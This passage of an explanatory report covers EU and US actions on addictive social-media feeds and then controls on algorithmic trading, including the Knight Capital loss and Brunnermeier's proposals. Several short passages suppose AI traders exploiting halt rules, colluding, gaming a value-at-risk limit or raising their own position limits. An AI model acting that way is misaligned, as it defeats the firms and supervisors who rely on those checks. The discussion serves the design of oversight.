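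On 10 July, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) announced similar findings against Meta. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default and a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented". Meta could meet the last demand by changing weights alone, but the phrase doesn't specify how large the change would have to be.

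A second case against TikTok concerns the recommender more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, from 6 November, describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more a person interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Its complaint doesn't depend on TikTok's predictions being wrong, since a feed that shows sad videos to someone who keeps watching them may be predicting very accurately.

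All three findings are preliminary, and none of the cases seems to have had a final decision by early December 2026. PPC Land notes that the July finding carries no penalty by itself and that Meta can defend itself before the Commission decides. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that a final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in sales in 2025, 6% of which would be about $11 billion.

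TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November, it accused the Commission of distorting how the platform works and said it gives users direct control over what they see. Those controls are a weak defence if few people use them or if pressing "Not interested" doesn't remove the subject from their feeds.

A stronger objection, made on Verfassungsblog, is that the legal basis for the Meta findings is contestable and their purpose largely strategic and symbolic. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, draws on Amnesty International's research to support the cases, but also thinks the Act lacks clear standards. She wants binding design rules that companies must prove they follow, and sees two proposed laws, the EU Kids Act and the Digital Fairness Act, as an opportunity to introduce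 them.

The sleep campaign is relevant to the breaks the Commission wants. The recommender wouldn't rank a full-screen pause against other videos, as it does a reminder clip. But it would still train on what people watch before and after the pause, so a fair test would have to follow viewers for weeks.

### American settlements and state laws

In the United States, lawsuits have forced more changes than regulators have. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection laws, according to QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded one plaintiff almost $6 million. About 2,400 more addiction suits can proceed after an August decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question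 Meta needed answered* (2026). The court did not rule on whether platforms are protected in these suits by Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what users post.

On 26 August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general while denying wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes payments of up to $17.1 billion, limits on teenagers' daily and night-time use, and an option for teenagers to switch to a chronological, unpersonalised feed. Meta must also give an independent auditor access to its systems and raw data, but the auditor's recommendations aren't binding and the public will probably not see the reports. Two days later, the settlement still needed a judge's approval (Fortune, 2026).

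Teenagers have to choose Meta's chronological feed themselves, so the low adoption of Meta's other tools is a serious concern. TikTok's September settlement with Alabama goes further. It ends the customised "For You" page for teenagers there and adds a two-hour daily limit and an overnight curfew (Mallon, 2026, *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*).

Both settlements pay the states more if other parties also agree to terms. About $5 billion of Meta's total depends on its competitors accepting similar obligations. According to Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, TikTok will pay Alabama $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Keller could find no precedent for a company paying states to impose rules on its competitors. But there is a practical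 case for common rules, because a platform that is alone in making its feed less engaging may lose teenagers to its competitors.

A California law, SB 976, bars companies from using algorithmic feeds to deliver content to children without their parents' consent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge has again refused requests from Meta, Google and TikTok to block the law.

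### Is a personalised feed speech?

The companies' main argument against such laws is that the First Amendment protects their feeds. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects platforms' choices about content because those choices "give the feed a particular expressive quality". Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, cites that ruling against the settlement. He argues that the states used the threat of a ruinous lawsuit to obtain restrictions they could not have imposed directly. For example, under the settlement, Meta hides like counts from teenagers by default, although the Ninth Circuit had provisionally blocked a similar rule in California.

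Defenders answer that Meta agreed to the terms voluntarily. Kosseff doubts that a company facing a possible liability of $1.4 trillion had much choice, and adds that Meta can't give away its users' rights. He also objects that checking who is a teenager means collecting information about everyone, which threatens anonymous speech.

Teenagers have a separate interest in what they can read. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey (2026) argues in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* that SB 976 stops teenagers from receiving recommended posts by other users. The state can reply that they may still search for posts and follow accounts. Those options are less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know whom to follow, such as an isolated teenager looking for people with the same illness.

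*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge in the California case considered a personalised feed a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech. The comparison fits X's model, which predicts reactions from a person's past behaviour, better than it fits the whole recommender, because people at X choose the weights that turn those predictions into a ranking. Epstein and colleagues also found a mismatch between some users' values and their feeds, which suggests that the feeds were at best a distorted reflection of those users.

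A company could defend its choice of those weights as speech because it involves editorial judgement. This defence is harder to make if the company chose the weights only because they increased the time people spent on the app, since it would struggle to say what message they express. The defence also becomes harder the more the company attributes its feed to learned predictions of engagement.

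## Checking, limiting and stopping trading systems

A faulty trading system can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour, so firms can't wait to understand a fault before acting on it. They test systems in advance, limit the orders that systems can send, and keep ways to stop them. Most of these controls are based on what a system does, so firms can use them without knowing why it does it.

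| When | Control | What it needs to know about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Validation | Its purpose, data, assumptions and past results |
| Before use | Stress tests and staged release | How it behaves in difficult conditions and in small live trades |
| At each order | Limits on price, size and exposure | Nothing |
| During trading | Monitoring | What its normal behaviour looks like |
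| During trading | Kill switch | Which orders belong to it |
| Across the market | Circuit breaker | Nothing |

### Validating a model

*Model validation* means checking whether a model performs as expected and finding where it stops being reliable. American banks followed validation guidance known as SR 11-7 from 2011 until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that validators examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it as conditions change.

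A learned model can pass validation without a theory behind it. The guidance says that examining a model's theory may be impractical, and suggests using interpretability measures or comparisons with other models instead. Validators still need to know what the model is for, because a price forecaster that works well for small orders may fail for orders large enough to move the price. The guidance warns that even a sound, accurate model can be risky if people misuse it.

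SR 26-2 leaves large gaps. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and many trading firms are not banks. It also sets no enforceable standards, so regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe or unlawful practices. It covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A forecasting model trained on past prices is therefore covered, but a language-model agent that decides what to buy is not. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

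### Stress tests, small trades and retraining

In the European Union, firms that trade with algorithms must follow RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The standard requires them to test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change.

One required stress test checks whether a firm's trading systems can handle high message volumes. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, explains that the systems should cope with twice the peak volume of the previous six months. If a firm's busiest day in that period brought 5 million messages, it should test with 10 million. The test shows whether the systems keep running under load, but not whether their decisions remain sensible.

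Firms test an algorithm's decisions by running it in simulated markets. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined how ten firms that trade with their own money do this. Some invented stressful scenarios, some replayed past crises and some did both. The better firms quickly added new crises to their tests, while others covered too few situations. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on that company's simulations.

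Replaying a crisis is a weaker test for a learned system than for a fixed rule, because the system may have trained on the same crisis. Recorded prices also don't react to new orders, so a replay can't show whether the system's selling would make a crash worse.

Small live trades avoid both problems. The FCA found that firms generally released algorithms slowly. Some began with pilot trades that staff examined closely, and many repeated the full review of an established algorithm before using it in another market. But pilot trades are too small to reveal the effect of large orders and are unlikely to coincide with a crisis.

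A system that keeps learning can also change after it has passed its tests. ESMA lists retraining as a change after which firms should consider testing again. It warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if each recalibration raises the typical order size by 1%, no single one looks important, but the order size doubles after 70.

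The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, wants firms to be able to show that safeguards against market abuse still work after retraining, which can weaken them. It proposes that firms keep records of model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and human interventions. An overseer could then find out when a system's behaviour changed, even if they couldn't explain why.

### Limits on each order

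A firm can place a separate program between a trading system and the market to block unacceptable orders. In the United States, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have such controls. The controls must be reasonably designed to stop orders with mistaken prices or sizes, duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset financial limit. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The European Union's RTS 6 also requires limits on the price and size of orders.

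Suppose a share trades at £25. A firm allows prices within 5% of the market price, orders of up to £100,000 and a total position of up to £2 million. If a fault makes the system bid £52 a share, the price limit blocks the order. If the system tries to buy 60,000 shares in one order, the size limit blocks it. If the system keeps ordering 4,000 shares, each order is worth £100,000 and passes both checks, but the position limit blocks the 21st order.

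The position limit works only if it counts orders still waiting to trade. If it counts only completed trades, and the system sends 100 orders before the first trade is reported, all 100 pass and the firm may end up with £10 million of shares.

Limits can cap the losses from mistakes that nobody has diagnosed. For example, the bond trader learned from decades of falling interest rates to hold long-term bonds. With a position limit of £2 million and bonds with a duration of 15, it would lose about £300,000 if rates rose by one percentage point. The limit would cap the loss even if the firm did not know the forecast was wrong, but it would not correct the forecast.

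Limits are much less useful against manipulation. In the AFM's spoofing example, each misleading buy order could have an ordinary price and size, so a firm would have to look for a pattern across many orders. The FCA found that some firms considered misconduct more thoroughly in surveillance after trading than in tests beforehand.

### Monitoring and kill switches

RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time and issue alerts within five seconds of a problem. Firms must also have a *kill switch*, a control that stops one system or firm from trading and cancels its open orders.

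Monitoring is good at catching a system that suddenly sends a hundred times its usual number of orders, but much worse at catching a forecast that has slowly stopped working. The coin-toss trading system described earlier has an expected profit of £50 a year and a standard deviation of £50. Suppose the firm switches it off as soon as it is £50 down for the year. This would happen in about 9% of years if the system still worked, and in only 32% of years if the pattern had disappeared and the system was just guessing. A tighter loss limit would catch more failures but also stop more working systems.

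A kill switch can work even if nobody knows why a system is misbehaving, but it has to be able to identify and reach the system's orders. This can be hard when another company supplies the algorithm. ESMA says that contracts should let a trading firm suspend such an algorithm without the supplier's consent, and that the firm remains responsible for following the rules.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

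On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty installation of ordinary software. The fault did not involve anything a model had learned, but several of these controls could have contained it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

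| Time | What happened | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when to stop, but didn't retest Power Peg | Retesting the old code |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installed the new code but missed one of eight servers, leaving Power Peg on it | A check by a second technician |
| 1 August, from 8:01 am | Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Treating the emails as alerts |
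| 9:30 am | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping | Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |
| Around the opening | Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit | Linking a firm-wide limit to SMARS so that orders stopped automatically |
| During the search for the cause | Staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg there too | Clear instructions on when to disconnect |
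| About 10:15 am | The orders stopped | |

By then, SMARS had turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

If its positions grew steadily, Knight was adding about $2.5 million a second and would have passed the account's $2 million limit in under one second. An automatic stop after five seconds would have left it with about $12 million of unwanted positions. At the same rate of loss, Knight would have lost less than $1 million.

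Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed positions but not their limits. The screen gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff could have stopped the orders without understanding Power Peg, but they kept SMARS connected while they tried to find the fault.

Knight had installed the new code in stages, but this probably revealed little because the exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August. Its compliance department had also concluded that the firm's controls met the market access rule, but the department's review mostly listed those controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

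A learned system that sent the same orders could have caused the same loss, and the same limits could have contained it. But better model validation might not have helped Knight. Even the current guidance, SR 26-2, excludes fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, and SMARS appears to fit that description.

### What later reviews found

More than a decade later, the FCA judged that all ten firms in its review had adequate controls for checking orders before the orders reached the market. Many applied these controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The FCA based its findings on documents, data and meetings, which are weaker evidence than a live test of the controls.

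The review also found weaknesses like Knight's. Some firms had no formal written procedures for testing or releasing algorithms, or hadn't made clear who was responsible for each control. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work, but some knew too little to challenge the traders. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements about their progress in meeting the rules.

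National regulators across the EU carried out a joint review in 2024, two years after a flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA reports that most firms had built order limits into their trading, but that practices varied and were not always robust. Its 2026 briefing, which responds to those findings, is not binding, but the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

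### Pausing the whole market

A firm's limits apply only to its own orders. If 100 firms each sell £2 million of the same share, every order may be within its firm's limits while the price collapses. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that pauses trading across a market when prices move too far. On four days in March 2020, American exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 index fell by 7%.

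A circuit breaker only has to measure prices. Brunnermeier credits circuit breakers with helping to contain flash crashes, because a pause gives people time to work out what is happening and lets slower investors start buying. During the 2010 flash crash, trading in E-mini futures paused automatically for five seconds, and their price began to recover shortly afterward. This one case doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but it suggests that even a brief pause can help.

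A circuit breaker responds only to prices, so it can't distinguish a malfunction from bad news. A pause after bad news may delay a justified fall and trap people who need to sell. A market-wide breaker would also have been little use against Knight, whose orders pushed some shares up and others down without moving the whole market much. Brunnermeier adds that AI traders might learn to exploit the halt rules.

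### When stopping a system does harm

Brunnermeier's stronger objection to kill switches is that they can stop a system before it has finished protecting the firm against losses. Suppose a firm buys £50 million of shares and starts selling £50 million of index futures to protect itself if the market falls. If a kill switch stops the system after it has sold £20 million of futures, £30 million of the shares are unprotected. A 5% fall would then cost the firm about £1.5 million. If the firm had borrowed to buy the shares, its lenders might demand more cash and force it to sell, which could push prices down further.

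Stopping many firms at once would also remove liquidity, because algorithms provide most of the standing offers to buy and sell. Brunnermeier compares this with shutting down electronic payments in a country that has mostly stopped using cash. Human traders could not suddenly replace the algorithms, so he considers the kill switch an illusion in a market that depends on AI trading.

This objection is much weaker when only one firm is faulty. Stopping SMARS at 9:31 would have interrupted some customers' orders, but other brokers were still trading, and letting it run was far worse. The objection is strongest when many firms share a flawed model, because a supervisor would have to choose between leaving the flaw in place and removing much of the market's liquidity.

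Firms could use a partial stop that blocks new positions but lets the system finish its hedges. This requires a reliable way to tell which orders reduce risk. If the faulty system classifies the orders, the stop may fail too, so the firm needs separate code that can calculate its overall position.

### Approving orders without understanding them

A firm could instead require a person to approve important trades, but the threshold for approval is hard to set. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each order can check 960 in an eight-hour day, fewer than many trading systems send in a minute. A person who has to approve too many orders may accept them without looking, but one who sees only the largest will miss failures made up of small ones. Knight's erroneous trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a person who approved only large trades would probably have seen none of them.

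Brunnermeier argues, more fundamentally, that approval is meaningful only if the person understands the action. A trader may be able to tell that £52 is the wrong price for a £25 share, but not whether a learned system has a good reason to sell oil futures and buy airline shares. In that case, requiring a signature makes the trader liable for the trade without giving them more control over it.

Some regulators seem to share this concern. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. ESMA explains that if a computer chose the price, size or timing of an order, the EU's rules on algorithmic trading normally apply even if a trader authorised the order.

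Managers can be accountable for a trading system without approving each order. A manager who can't judge the airline trade can still decide beforehand how much the system may hold, how much it may lose and when staff must disconnect it. Those decisions depend on what the firm can afford to lose, which people can understand even when they can't follow the model.

### Brunnermeier's remedies and their costs

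Brunnermeier intends his proposals for an adverse scenario of asymmetric understanding, in which AI traders understand people much better than people understand AI traders. He expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks overall.

His main proposal is to divide markets into separate venues, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, a regulator could shut it and move essential trading to the slow one. People would also keep practising a skill they might otherwise lose. But each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers, so trading would usually be more expensive and investors would find it harder to share risks.

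The slow venue might also attract too little trading to take over in an emergency, since ESMA says that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. If the same shares traded on both venues, arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences, could spread a crash from one to the other, as they did in 2010. Blocking them would protect the slow venue but allow prices on the two to diverge.

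Brunnermeier also wants *blunt rules*, which are simple, strict and hard to get around. Value at risk, a common measure, shows why finely tuned rules can fail. It estimates the loss a portfolio should exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. Suppose a strategy earns £10,000 on 995 days out of 1,000 and loses £5 million on the other five. Its value at risk at the one-in-a-hundred level is zero, because it loses money on only 0.5% of days, but on average it loses about £15,000 a day. A year of 250 trading days also has a 29% chance of containing no loss. A system rewarded for profit within a value-at-risk limit could therefore learn this strategy without any intention to deceive.

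A cap on the total size of positions would limit the damage, but it would also restrict low-risk trades. A fund that owns £50 million of one bond and bets against £50 million of a nearly identical bond takes little risk, yet a simple cap would count its positions as £100 million. Brunnermeier accepts this drawback, saying that blunt rules "tax good and bad risk alike", and describes such rules as a retreat.

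He suggests *liability for outcomes* to deal with collusion among trading programs, which can arise without messages or clear intent. The burden of proof would shift from regulators to firms, which would have to show that their conduct was lawful. This would make some cases easier to pursue, but it could punish a firm for a pattern that depends on its competitors. A firm whose program had merely learned to trade too cautiously, through over-pruning, might struggle to prove its innocence.

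Brunnermeier would also change how markets work to make it harder for programs to detect and punish a competitor. For example, an exchange could collect orders over a short period and execute them together at one price. Everyone would wait slightly longer to trade, and people who need to react quickly to news would find it harder.

Another proposal against collusion is to require different kinds of trading system, or *diverse architectures*, because Brunnermeier thinks programs settle into collusion more easily when they are alike. He cites the simulated run on a fund, but that research tested coordination in general and compared only one language model with one simple kind of Q-learner. Programs of different kinds might still learn to collude. The rule could also force some firms to use systems they consider worse, and supervisors would need much better information about which systems firms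 use.

Finally, Brunnermeier suggests that supervisors should always have a more capable AI model than the public does. This would help them search for abuse and test rules, but it could delay useful products. A stronger model also might not let supervisors explain a trader's decisions.

### Are existing controls enough?

The industry body FMSB thinks existing controls are mostly adequate for today's systems. It argues that attempts to explain complex models will reach practical limits, so firms should concentrate on the models' outputs and on independent limits outside the AI. It wants every system to have one person responsible for its code and another for its use in the business, with alerts and the means to step in. It also thinks risk depends more on the task a system performs than on whether it uses AI.

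This is persuasive for errors by individual firms. Price, size and position limits work the same way whether an order comes from a learned model, an old function or a person who typed the wrong number. But the case for relying on existing model-risk guidance has weakened. In February 2026, FMSB cited SR 11-7 as a framework that applies equally to AI and older models, but the guidance that replaced SR 11-7 two months later excluded generative and agentic AI. This gap may not matter much yet, because FMSB knows of no generative AI in direct trading applications, but it will matter more if firms start trading with language-model agents.

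FMSB also recognises that its argument depends on the controls staying independent. It says the risks would change if AI systems operated with full autonomy or became part of the control layer. For instance, a learned program that sets its own position limit could raise the limit because of the same mistaken forecast that leads it to buy.

The argument is weakest for problems that involve several firms. In one of FMSB's examples, two firms use reinforcement learning to quote prices for corporate bonds, and both systems withdraw their quotes in response to the same event. FMSB says that model validation, monitoring and testing address such problems, as they do for other automated strategies. But neither firm can normally test its system against the other's. Order limits don't help either, because they only stop a system from trading too much. AFM has called for a debate on whether additional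 powers are appropriate when interactions between models disrupt a market.
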